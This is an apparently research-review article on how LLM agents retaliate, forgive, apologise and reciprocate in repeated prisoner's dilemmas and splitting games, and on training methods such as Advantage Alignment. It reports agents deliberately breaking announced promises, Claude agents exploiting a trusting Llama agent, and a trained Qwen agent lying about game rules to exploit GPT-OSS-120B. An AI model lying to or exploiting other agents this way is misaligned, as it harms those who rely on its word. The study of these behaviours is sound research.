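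Extra reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models forgave a defection. The versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering forgave less than the standard versions. But DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, forgave 22.8% of defections, compared with 8.8% for DeepSeek V3.

### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

Forgiveness rates do not show why a model keeps retaliating. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked for the cause in the text a model writes before choosing a move. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted partners: tit-for-tat, Grim Trigger, an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector and a random player.

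The prompt showed the last ten rounds and the 70% chance that the game would continue after each round, but not how the partner made its choices. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of partner it was facing and one about its next move. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

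The model had the most trouble with tit-for-tat. It gave the correct description of this partner an average probability of 0.56 in the first ten rounds and 0.43 in the last ten, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated in the record, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a partner that always defects.

Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model had started every cycle of retaliation. It had an accurate record of the moves but mistook retaliation for a fixed hostile policy. The same mistake could prolong a cycle that began with a misread move.

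The error also lowered the expected score. With a 70% chance of another round after each round, a player that returns to cooperation after mutual defection with tit-for-tat can expect 7 points over the rest of the game, getting nothing in the first round and 3 points in each later one. A player that keeps defecting can expect only 3.3.

More reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat, though reasoning improved its play against the other four partners. Against tit-for-tat, the average probability it gave the better move fell from 0.71 before any reasoning to 0.35 after the full reasoning. In 95% of the rounds that ended with a wrong description of tit-for-tat, the model had reached the right one earlier and then abandoned it. In the 17th round of one game, for example, the reasoning mentioned tit-for-tat as a possibility near the start, then turned to whether the partner was trying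 to punish or exploit the player.

The short record made the mistake harder to avoid. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the prompt contains the same moves whether the partner is tit-for-tat or a constant defector. Contrite tit-for-tat has a similar problem when its log no longer shows who defected first. A longer history might help, or the model could cooperate once and see whether the partner cooperates in return. The model would lose at most one point by trying this with a constant defector.

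Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied only one model, and a larger one might recognise tit-for-tat more reliably. Their scripted partners also made no errors.

### How much the prompt changes the result

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how strongly cooperation depends on the way a prompt presents the same game. In each of 30 runs per condition, two copies of a model played ten rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. The prompt told each copy to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behaviour and stay competitive.

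Copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves when these instructions were written in ordinary prose, but in only 23.0% when they were written as a bulleted list. The layout may not be the only cause, because the list also makes staying strategic and competitive a separate instruction. Even so, a developer could easily make such a change without expecting it to affect how agents treat each other.

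The next table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that Ye and colleagues found between any two versions of each part of the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the player's instructions | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

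The differences of 9.0 and 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and of 2.7 and 1.0 points in the last row, could be due to chance. Changing the history from a table to a narrative or adding summary statistics therefore clearly affected only GPT-5.2.

The effect of format also depends on the partner. Changing from prose to a list altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted strategies and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Retaliation could explain the larger effect, since a model that defects more often against its copy also faces more defections. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive to format when playing a copy, but DeepSeek V3.2 was slightly less sensitive. Ye and colleagues measured overall cooperation rather than forgiveness, so it's impossible to tell from their figures how much of the effect comes from retaliation.

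Results for the same model also differ widely between studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of moves in a tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, where play had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but in only 28.5% of moves in Affonso's games. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 88% and 50%. The studies used different games, partners, prompts and endings, so the gap has no single explanation. To predict how an agent will respond to an error, a developer needs to measure its forgiveness rate with the prompt and partners it will have in use.

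### Games in which moves go wrong

If the program used in the experiments by Ye and colleagues cannot interpret a model's reply as a move, it prompts the model once more and then records a defection. A model that meant to cooperate but answered in the wrong format would therefore appear to have defected. This accidental implementation error can turn cooperation into defection but never the reverse. Such errors would eventually end cooperation between two strict reciprocators. Affonso instead excludes matches with unreadable replies, which make up less than 1% of the total.

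Few experiments deliberately flip moves while a language model is playing. Willis and colleagues flipped 10% of moves, but in matches between strategies that the models had written in advance. The move-by-move studies above rely on defections that the partner chose, and only Akata and colleagues told the model that mistakes could happen.

A more direct test would vary the errors and the warning separately. Researchers could flip moves in half of the games and mention the error rate in half of the prompts, then compare how models respond to the first defection after several rounds of mutual cooperation. The test would also need deliberate defectors, because a warning that makes a model forgive accidents may also make it easier to exploit.

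## Apologies, explanations and lies between agents

An agent that can only choose moves has to respond to a suspected betrayal with another move. Agents that exchange messages can also announce what they are about to do, ask what a partner meant, apologise, or offer to make up for a loss. Any of these might stop a retaliation cycle early. But agents can misread messages too, and a partner that defects on purpose can send the same messages.

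Most experiments on such messages study deliberate or imposed defections, so they show how models use apologies and promises but not how well these repair a misreading.

### What the sender has to know

| Message | Who sends it | What the sender has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before an ambiguous act | the agent about to act | a partner could take the act for a defection |
| Question about intent | the agent that feels wronged | its own reading could be wrong |
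| Apology | the agent that defected | it defected |
| Apology with compensation | the agent that defected | it defected, and its partner lost something |

If B misreads A, A has nothing to apologise for, which is also why contrition fails in that case. A could have helped only by predicting the mistake and warning B. B can ask a question before it retaliates, or apologise once it learns that its retaliation was a mistake.

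### One status message, with and without a question

Suppose again that A sends B survey data and B sends back analysis. In round 3, A puts the third batch in the shared folder and posts a status message: "I'm holding batch 3 for your analysis." A means that it has set the data aside for B to use, but B thinks A is withholding the data until B sends its analysis.

If B asks nothing, it withholds its analysis in round 4. A finds no analysis and writes that it will withhold the next batch. B reads this second message correctly, and the message seems to confirm its reading of the first. If both play tit-for-tat, each earns 15 points over rounds 4 to 9 instead of 18, and the transcript fills with accurate complaints.

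Now suppose that before round 4, B asks A whether it can use batch 3 now or whether A is waiting for the analysis first. A replies that the batch is ready and names the folder. B opens the file, and both keep cooperating. The question mentions both possibilities, so A is less likely to take it as an accusation, and B can check the answer. If B had asked why A was refusing to deliver, A would have had a second misunderstanding to deal with.

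Asking costs almost nothing if the answer arrives before B's next move. If it doesn't, B has to cooperate for one more round while it waits. Suppose six rounds remain, and B thinks there is a probability *q* that A has become a constant defector. Otherwise, A is a tit-for-tat player that B has misread. Waiting costs B 1 point against the defector and saves it 3 points against the tit-for-tat player, so it pays as long as

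3(1 − *q*) > *q*,

or whenever *q* is below 75%. This assumes that B gets a truthful answer or can check it.

A model that is sure it has understood its partner's action has no reason to ask about it. A developer could therefore require agents to ask before they first retaliate. Like waiting for a second defection, this gives an innocent partner some protection. It also helps when agent A uses the same phrase every week, because agent B can learn what A means by it.

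### When models apologise

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, pairing each model with a copy of itself. They told the agents that they had just played a round of the prisoner's dilemma in which both had cooperated, both had defected, only the first had defected, or only the second had. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in up to 30 words, and gave a reason for its decision. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, both chose a move for the next round, which ended the trial.

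The experimenters imposed the defections by writing "You chose Option A" into the prompt, where Option A meant defection, so the models neither chose to defect nor did so by accident. A model might apologise differently for an upload that had failed without its knowledge.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they were told in the prompt that they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Mistral Large 3 apologised as often after being exploited as after exploiting its partner, so its apologies are little help in working out who was at fault. Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between, and in one version of the game it apologised after mutual cooperation.

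In most trials, the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it. This history affected Claude most. After defecting alone, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised after the earlier round, but in only 23% if it alone had apologised. Agents may therefore be less likely to apologise again when their last apology was not returned.

### Whether cooperation follows

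The table shows how often each agent cooperated in the next round after an apology.

| Model | Apologiser, after defecting alone | Its partner | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always went back to cooperating after they apologised for defecting against a partner that had cooperated, although the partner often punished them anyway. A contrite player and its victim would behave the same way in the first round after an offence. The contrite player would then accept the punishment without retaliating, but the trials ended too soon to show whether the models would.

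The same habits might shorten a cycle that starts with a misreading. When B misreads A and retaliates, B defects alone, believing that A defected alone one round earlier. GPT-5.5's average apology rate implies that it apologised in at least 80% of trials with this history. Suppose each agent apologises after retaliating and goes back to cooperation. If its partner retaliates a third of the time, as GPT-5.5's did, a cycle would last about 1.5 retaliations on average, counting B's first. With Gemini's rate it would last about 2.2. These estimates are rough because they assume that single-round rates hold over a whole cycle.

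It is also unclear how much the apologies contributed. Agents could apologise in every trial, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini did so after nearly all their defections, so there are almost no trials without an apology to compare for those two models. Claude cooperated 73% of the time when it apologised for defecting alone and 41% when it didn't. Mistral showed the reverse pattern after mutual defection, cooperating 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't. The models chose when to apologise, so whatever led Claude to apologise may also have led it to cooperate.

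The models' stated reasons were no better a guide to what followed. When Claude had defected alone and said it was apologising to repair trust, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of trials, compared with about 23% when Mistral gave the same reason.

### Apologies with compensation

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points (all scores were penalties). No model took on any points unless it had defected, and only Mistral took on any after mutual defection. The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which only the agent itself had defected. All four models apologised in every one of these trials. The last three columns cover only the trials in which the agent took on points.

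| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Payer cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 points | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 points | 60% | 3% | 3% |

The best evidence that payment helps comes from Gemini's trials. Gemini cooperated after every apology, but its partner cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment and in only 4 of the 22 without one. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Gemini decided when to pay, so the payments may not have caused it. GPT-5.5 paid in every trial but one, so its trials with and without a payment can't be meaningfully compared.

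In the trials with Claude, both agents cooperated in 3 of the 14 with a payment and 9 of the 16 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Mistral paid in every trial, but the other agent almost never forgave it.

Ufeoshi and colleagues showed both agents their adjusted penalties in the prompt, but no later payoff depended on them. An agent that had to give up part of a real budget might pay less often, and its partner might take the payment more seriously.

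### Chat with a partner that rarely defects

In free conversation, players can make promises, ask questions and explain their moves as well as apologize. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 180 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 and another 54 play each other. Each person played seven matches, and each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The table covers the people who played with GPT-5.2.

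| | No chat | Chat before the match | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by the person | 49% | 84% | 85% |
| Matches in which cooperation broke down | 64% | 27% | 32% |
| People estimated to always defect | 40.2% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| People estimated to use Grim Trigger | 40.0% | 55.6% | 12.4% |
| People estimated to always cooperate | 5.6% | 13.7% | 40.1% |

A single conversation before the match sharply raised cooperation and almost eliminated constant defection. The sessions without chat took place in Birmingham and the others in Lancaster, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it.

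The conversations mainly helped people agree to cooperate. There was little to repair, because both players saw every move correctly and GPT-5.2 began at least nine in ten matches by cooperating. When cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first.

Cooperation of this kind might be fragile if players could misread each other's moves or messages. With chat before the match, more than half of the participants appeared to use Grim Trigger, which responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. That estimate is uncertain because only about 16% of rounds came after a defection, and in all other rounds Grim Trigger looks the same as tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. GPT-5.2 was also unforgiving. Without chat, it punished almost every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about 60% of cases it kept punishing until the match ended.

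Chat during play may be more useful when errors occur. Anwar and Georgalos based their design on an experiment with human players by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler (2024), in which 10% of the signals about moves were wrong. Cooperation in that experiment was higher when players talked before every round than when they talked only once.

Players kept at least 94% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but they carried out only half of their threats to punish. An agent that treated every threat as a defection would therefore start some conflicts over threats that its partner would not have carried out.

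People also asked the AI about its plans in about a third of their chats, twice as often as they asked another person. These questions show that people are willing to ask an AI what it intends, but since they were about future moves, they don't show whether asking prevents retaliation.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that four small open-weight models also played more steadily when they could talk first, with a few exceptions, mainly when the prompt described a social or team setting. Steadier play isn't necessarily more cooperative, since two agents that always defect against each other are also steady.

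### Unreadable messages and misjudged intent

Even a meaningless message can affect cooperation. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) replaced the messages between two copies of a model with random numbers. When two Mistral Large agents told to be cooperative played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in 59% of moves after seeing random numbers. The rate was 95% across the other conditions, which included ordinary messages, numbers written by the models themselves and no messages at all.

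In 53 tests across models, games and assigned personalities, Buscemi and colleagues found no link between which random numbers an agent received and its move in one-round games. Receiving an unintelligible message may have been enough to change Mistral's behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted differently, tending to cooperate more in the final round of ten-round games after random numbers than after readable messages or none.

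Readable messages also had mixed effects. In the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish instructions cooperated in 18% of moves when they could write in ordinary language and in 96% when they exchanged numbers. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* that the effect can depend on which language the agents use. Messages made Llama 4 Maverick cooperate more in Arabic and in most English games, but less in Vietnamese.

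Random numbers simulate misreading poorly, however, because a misread message seems clear to its reader. The apology experiment includes closer examples. In one, two Claude agents both wrote that they wanted to cooperate, but one proposed the cooperative option and the other proposed the option that meant defection. Each then chose the option the other had proposed, so one defected and the other cooperated, which would look like a betrayal to anyone who saw only the moves.

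Mistral produced a similar mismatch more consistently. In the compensation experiment, after its partner had defected alone, Mistral apologised and recommended that both choose the defecting option to restore cooperation. It chose that option itself in all 30 trials, while its partner cooperated in 21. Ufeoshi and colleagues could not tell whether Mistral had confused the options or was being strategic, and its partner would face the same difficulty.

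Models can also misjudge a partner that says nothing. In one trial from *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), messages arrived five seconds late. An agent that had defected took the lack of retaliation to mean that its partner was patient, and defected again.

These examples show that models misjudge intent but not how often, and none of these experiments measures how much retaliation follows. Researchers could measure both by having an agent cooperate and report its move in either clear or ambiguous words, then asking the receiver what it thinks the agent did. The share of wrong answers would give the probability *a* of mistaking cooperation for defection, and further rounds would show how long retaliation lasts. Letting the receiver ask one question in half of the games would test whether asking helps.

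### When broken promises are deliberate

An agent that accepts every apology cooperates unconditionally with any partner that has learned to apologise. The partner could defect and apologise in every round, earning 5 points each time while the agent earns none. The Nottingham experiments with people showed that false excuses are also common.

Language models also make false promises, and often plan to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its move. Depending on the game and the model, agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned more than 90% of the breaks in private.

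One of the games shows how much an agent can lose by trusting others. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. All do better if everyone orders cheaply, but each gains by ordering the expensive meal at the others' expense. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent joined four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, the Claude agents announced that they would order cheaply, then ordered expensive meals. The Llama agent tended to follow the announcements. It averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

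The instructions may have encouraged such plans, since they told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say. The games also involved a real conflict of interest, so they show how often models lie when they benefit from lying, but not how often an apology after a misunderstanding is false.

An agent that punished every broken announcement would also retaliate against false statements that harmed nobody. In all-Llama groups, the diners mostly announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. They broke 98.4% of their announcements but averaged 2.99 points, close to the 3 points they would get if everyone always ordered cheaply.

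### Making false apologies less profitable

Compensation can remove the gain from a false apology. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, an agent that defects alone gets 5 points and its partner gets 0. If the defector then gives its partner 3 points, the partner has 3 and the defector has 2, which is less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating.

After a misreading, though, the innocent agent would pay the compensation. Compensation would also give B a reason to make false accusations, as in the theoretical schemes with public reports. It would be fairer for B to pay for its retaliation once the two agents have discovered the mistake. But payment doesn't guarantee cooperation, since Claude and Mistral often defected right after paying.

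Agents can catch some false excuses by checking a record of actions. If A says it delivered a file, B can look in the folder. If A says it meant to deliver the file but the upload failed, B also needs the upload log, and no record of actions can directly show what A intended.

Agents also have to use the record. Shi and colleagues showed every agent all announcements, moves and payoffs after each round, but the Llama agent kept being exploited. A record of kept promises can also mislead. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played a dining game together, they soon stopped lying and announced that they would order expensive meals. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although they kept ordering the same meals as before.

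An agent can limit the damage from false excuses, without having to recognise a lie, by limiting how many excuses it accepts. Suppose B accepts one excuse in every ten rounds and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. A partner that defects and apologises in every round earns 18 points over ten rounds, instead of the 50 it would earn if B accepted every excuse. Steady cooperation would earn it 30. A partner that uses its one excuse for a deliberate defection still gains 2 points, and B loses 3.

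This protection harms an honest partner that needs more than one excuse. If B independently misreads 5% of A's cooperative moves, it will misread at least two in about 9% of ten-round periods. If it misreads one move in eight, this rises to 36%. If B misreads the same phrase every time, A uses its only excuse on the first misreading and faces retaliation from the second onwards. B can avoid this by recording what A meant by the phrase, as well as the fact that A has used its excuse.

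## Training models to reciprocate and to forgive

A developer can write a limit on excuses into an agent's instructions, but the model may not follow it. Training can change how the model responds to a suspected betrayal even without instructions. In most of the studies below, language models play repeated games during training, and their payoffs or a moral score determine which moves become more likely. The games involve real conflicts of interest, and the best-documented ones contain no misreadings, so any conclusions about misreading are inferences.

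### Why training on payoffs leads to defection

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible replies in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the model plays many games by sampling replies from its policy. A reply's advantage is the total points the model earned from that round onwards, minus the average from comparable games. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Later points usually count for less in the total, with each round's weight equal to the previous round's weight multiplied by a discount factor γ.

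Whether defection has a positive advantage depends on how the partner responds. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points at once. Suppose the defection lowers the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by *r*, and the agent itself cooperates in that round. The expected loss is then 3*r* points. If γ is 0.9, the defection pays whenever

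2 > 0.9 × 3*r*,

or whenever *r* is below about 74 percentage points. Two agents that respond less strongly than this both learn to defect more. An agent that defects whatever its partner does gives the partner no reason to cooperate, so the decline feeds on itself. Neither agent takes into account that its defections are teaching the other to defect.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found this decline in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model against itself on ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, labelling the moves A and B so that the model could not rely on recognising the game. All the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and fell towards it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same decline in 20-round games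 between two copies of a small Gemma model, which ended up earning 1 point a round.

Small neural networks had shown this tendency since the 1990s. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues got such networks to learn tit-for-tat with a method called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its moves affect what its partner learns. However, the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

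Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) found in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* that training on game payoffs taught a model to defect even against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, where *r* is 100 points and cooperation should earn more. This would happen if training credited each move mainly with the payoff from its own round. Such short horizons are common in language-model training. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to adapt a widely used training library because its default method handles only tasks with a single decision and an immediate reward.

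### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It changes the credit that an agent's reply receives in training. Let *U*ₜ be the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *V*ₜ its partner's. Ordinary training uses *U*ₜ alone, while Advantage Alignment uses

credit in round *t* = *U*ₜ + βγ *V*ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ *U*ₖ.

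The sum adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. Training gives extra credit to moves that help the partner when the sum is positive, meaning the agent has been doing well, and to moves that hurt the partner when the sum is negative. The constant β sets the strength of this effect, and when β is zero, only ordinary training remains.

For example, suppose the partner's defection in round 3 gave the agent an advantage of −2, and its other earlier advantages were zero. Suppose also that the partner's advantage in round 4 is −2 if the agent defects and +2 if it cooperates. With the settings for the prisoner's dilemma (β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9), the added term for defecting in round 4 is

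0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × 0.9 × (−2) = 1.62.

The value for cooperating is −1.62. If the agent's advantage in round 3 had been +2, the signs would be reversed. The formula therefore rewards reciprocity even though it has no rule about defection.

In half of the training games, the agent played an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. The calculation also needs the partner's advantages, so two companies training their agents against each other would have to share reward data. After training, the agent sees only what an ordinary player would see.

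### The splitting games and the scores

The other two games involve dividing items. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls over ten rounds without exchanging messages. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know all the values. The agents simultaneously state how much of each item they want. If their claims exceed the supply, each receives a share in proportion to its claim. Their combined earnings are highest if each item goes to the agent that values it more, but each agent can gain by claiming everything.

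Trust-and-Split adds messages between the agents. Each agent receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, while the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one message before claiming coins, and both then see the hands and claims. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent who values them more, they average 50 points. If both always claim every coin, they receive five each and average 27.5 points.

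The table gives average points per round from Piche and colleagues' tests with Qwen-2.5-7B. The first-named agent's score comes first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors were simple programs. In Trust-and-Split, they were models trained to maximise the two agents' combined points or only their own.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
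| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Advantage Alignment agents cooperated well with each other and lost little to defectors, but they took advantage of partners that never retaliated. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to a constant defector. If they played strict tit-for-tat after that, they would average 0.9 points per round over ten rounds, and the defector would average 1.4.

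Piche and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the alignment term, every run ended in greedy play, and the payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 points to 1. Without earlier versions as partners, scores in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, about the level of mutual defection.

Training did not always work. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and one of the eight prisoner's dilemma runs was unstable. When Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

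In the published game records, the successful agents' behaviour resembles tit-for-tat. One Trust-and-Split agent punished a greedy claim in round 7 and returned to cooperation in round 9, after its partner had done so. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the splitting games.

### Learning to exploit fixed models

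Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen agent to maximise its own points in Trust-and-Split against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to gain at GPT-OSS-120B's expense by lying about the rules. When the agent held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, the agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim, using its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking the rule.

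A similar agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though Piche and colleagues ran that test only once. Both targets were 2025 models run with low reasoning effort, so current models might notice the lie. The same training against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent produced cooperation, because that agent retaliated against greedy claims.

An honest agent could also confuse the two hands, so a forgiving partner has some reason to let the false claim pass once. But if a model forgives anything that looks like a misunderstanding, an agent trained against it can learn to fake misunderstandings. GPT-OSS-120B could have avoided this loss without being less forgiving, because it could easily have checked the rule that rock beats scissors.

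### What training without errors leaves out

Piche and colleagues injected no errors during training or testing. In their prisoner's dilemma, every chosen move took effect and both agents saw it correctly. Chance entered the splitting games only through the values and hands. Garcia Segura and colleagues even removed one natural source of accidents. They penalized any reply that was not a legal move but left the round out of both agents' histories, so the reply could not look like a defection.

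Training can only shape an agent's responses to situations that occur during training, and misreadings never do. An agent that samples its moves will sometimes defect by chance, but less often as it learns to cooperate. If two trained agents average 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, exactly one of them can have defected in at most 8% of rounds.

The agents practiced responding to defection, especially by earlier, greedier versions of themselves. But those partners were likely to defect again, so retaliation was usually right. The agents had much less chance to learn how to respond when a reliable partner appears to defect once.

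If training produces strict tit-for-tat, one misreading in round 3 would start an echo that lasts until round 10, and two such agents would lose 7 points between them. In one of the published Split No-Comm games, the trained agent retaliated more harshly, defecting in both rounds 3 and 4 after its partner defected in round 2. If each agent answered a single defection with two, their punishments would overlap, and one misreading could lead to unbroken mutual defection.

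Tests without errors would not show whether an agent can end a cycle of retaliation. Strict tit-for-tat and its generous version behave identically when two cooperators see each other correctly, so an agent that lacks this ability can still score nearly 3 points with a copy of itself.

### What training for forgiveness would need

The most direct remedy is to add misreadings to training. The training program could show B a different move from the one A made but calculate payoffs from A's actual move. It would also have to keep B's payoff out of the prompt for a while, because B could infer from a payoff of 3 points that A had cooperated.

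Rare errors provide little training signal. If each agent misreads 1% of moves, about five in six ten-round games contain no misreading that could affect a later move. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which one action gives a reward of 1 whatever the partner does and another gives 1 only if the partner makes no mistake. At a 1% error rate, the average rewards are 1.00 and 0.99, so mistakes push a learner only weakly towards the safer action. Developers could use a higher error rate in training or start many games just after an apparent defection. Tennant and colleagues did something similar by starting their games from random histories, so the model also encountered defections that its partner might rarely have chosen.

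Forgiveness also has to pay within the horizon that training counts. If B misreads a tit-for-tat partner and retaliates, it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on in the echo instead of 3 in every round, so retaliation wins if only the first round counts. In a long game, forgiveness has the higher discounted total when

5/(1 − γ²) < 3/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above two thirds. Piche and colleagues' value of 0.9 meets this condition, so adding errors to their method would not require a longer horizon in general. But with three rounds left, B earns 10 points by retaliating and 9 by forgiving. Misreadings near the end of short games would therefore teach the wrong lesson, and a training program could avoid this with longer games or by ignoring errors in the last few rounds.

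An agent's training partners determine how it learns to interpret an apparent defection. If every partner always cooperates, every apparent defection is a mistake, and the agent can safely learn to ignore them all, which would make it easy to exploit. If partners instead deliberately defect in 1% of rounds and the agent misreads 1% of all moves, half of the defections it sees are real. Because constant defectors are identifiable from the first round, the agent also needs partners that cooperate for a while and then defect, and partners that learn to exploit it, since these can find whatever excuse for defecting it accepts.

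*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for training with varied partners, though it used small sequence models, not language models. Agents that played half of their games against randomly generated strategies learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only with another learner, or were told which partner they had, ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on having to work out the partner's strategy from its moves. Misreading those moves would make the strategy harder to work out.

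The timing of training may matter too. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies simple learners that adjust two probabilities, one of cooperating after cooperation and one of cooperating after defection. At first, the varied population rewarded them for lowering both. Agents that all learned at the same rate ended up always defecting. When their rates varied, some slow learners were still forgiving after the fast ones had become unforgiving, and the population eventually settled on generous tit-for-tat. A developer might therefore do better to introduce misreadings after agents have learned to cooperate, or to keep some forgiving partners fixed early in training.

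Learning from noisy games can be unstable. According to *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents that treat accidental defections as deliberate change their behaviour, and their partners then adapt, which makes the errors more damaging. The paper's learners, which are also not language models, try to infer what their partner intended. This helped against reciprocating partners, but it was fragile when both agents did it under heavy noise, and the learners did worse with it against exploitable opponents. The errors flipped the moves that agents made, so even this study does not test what happens when agents misread each other's moves.

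A developer also has to preserve the trained forgiveness rate when the model is deployed. In theory, the highest safe rate with these payoffs is one third. A model that assigns forgiveness a probability of one third in a given situation will forgive about that often at a temperature of 1, but never at a temperature of zero, because it then always chooses its most likely move.

### Rewarding cooperation whatever the partner does

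Training agents to maximise their combined points avoids most of these difficulties. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the total whatever the partner does, from 5 to 6 points if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. An agent with this objective has no reason to retaliate, so a misread move has no consequences.

In Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split results, agents with this protection scored lower when paired with each other. Two Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 points, including the two failed runs, while two agents trained on combined points averaged 49.9. Against a defector, the agents trained on combined points averaged only 17.5, compared with 26.2 for Advantage Alignment. If an agent's other partners are copies of itself, the agent trained on combined points, which cooperates unconditionally, scores higher until about half of its partners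 are defectors. That calculation assumes that partners don't change, but partners that learn will exploit an agent that never retaliates, as GPT-OSS-120B's losses suggest, and the share of defectors will grow.

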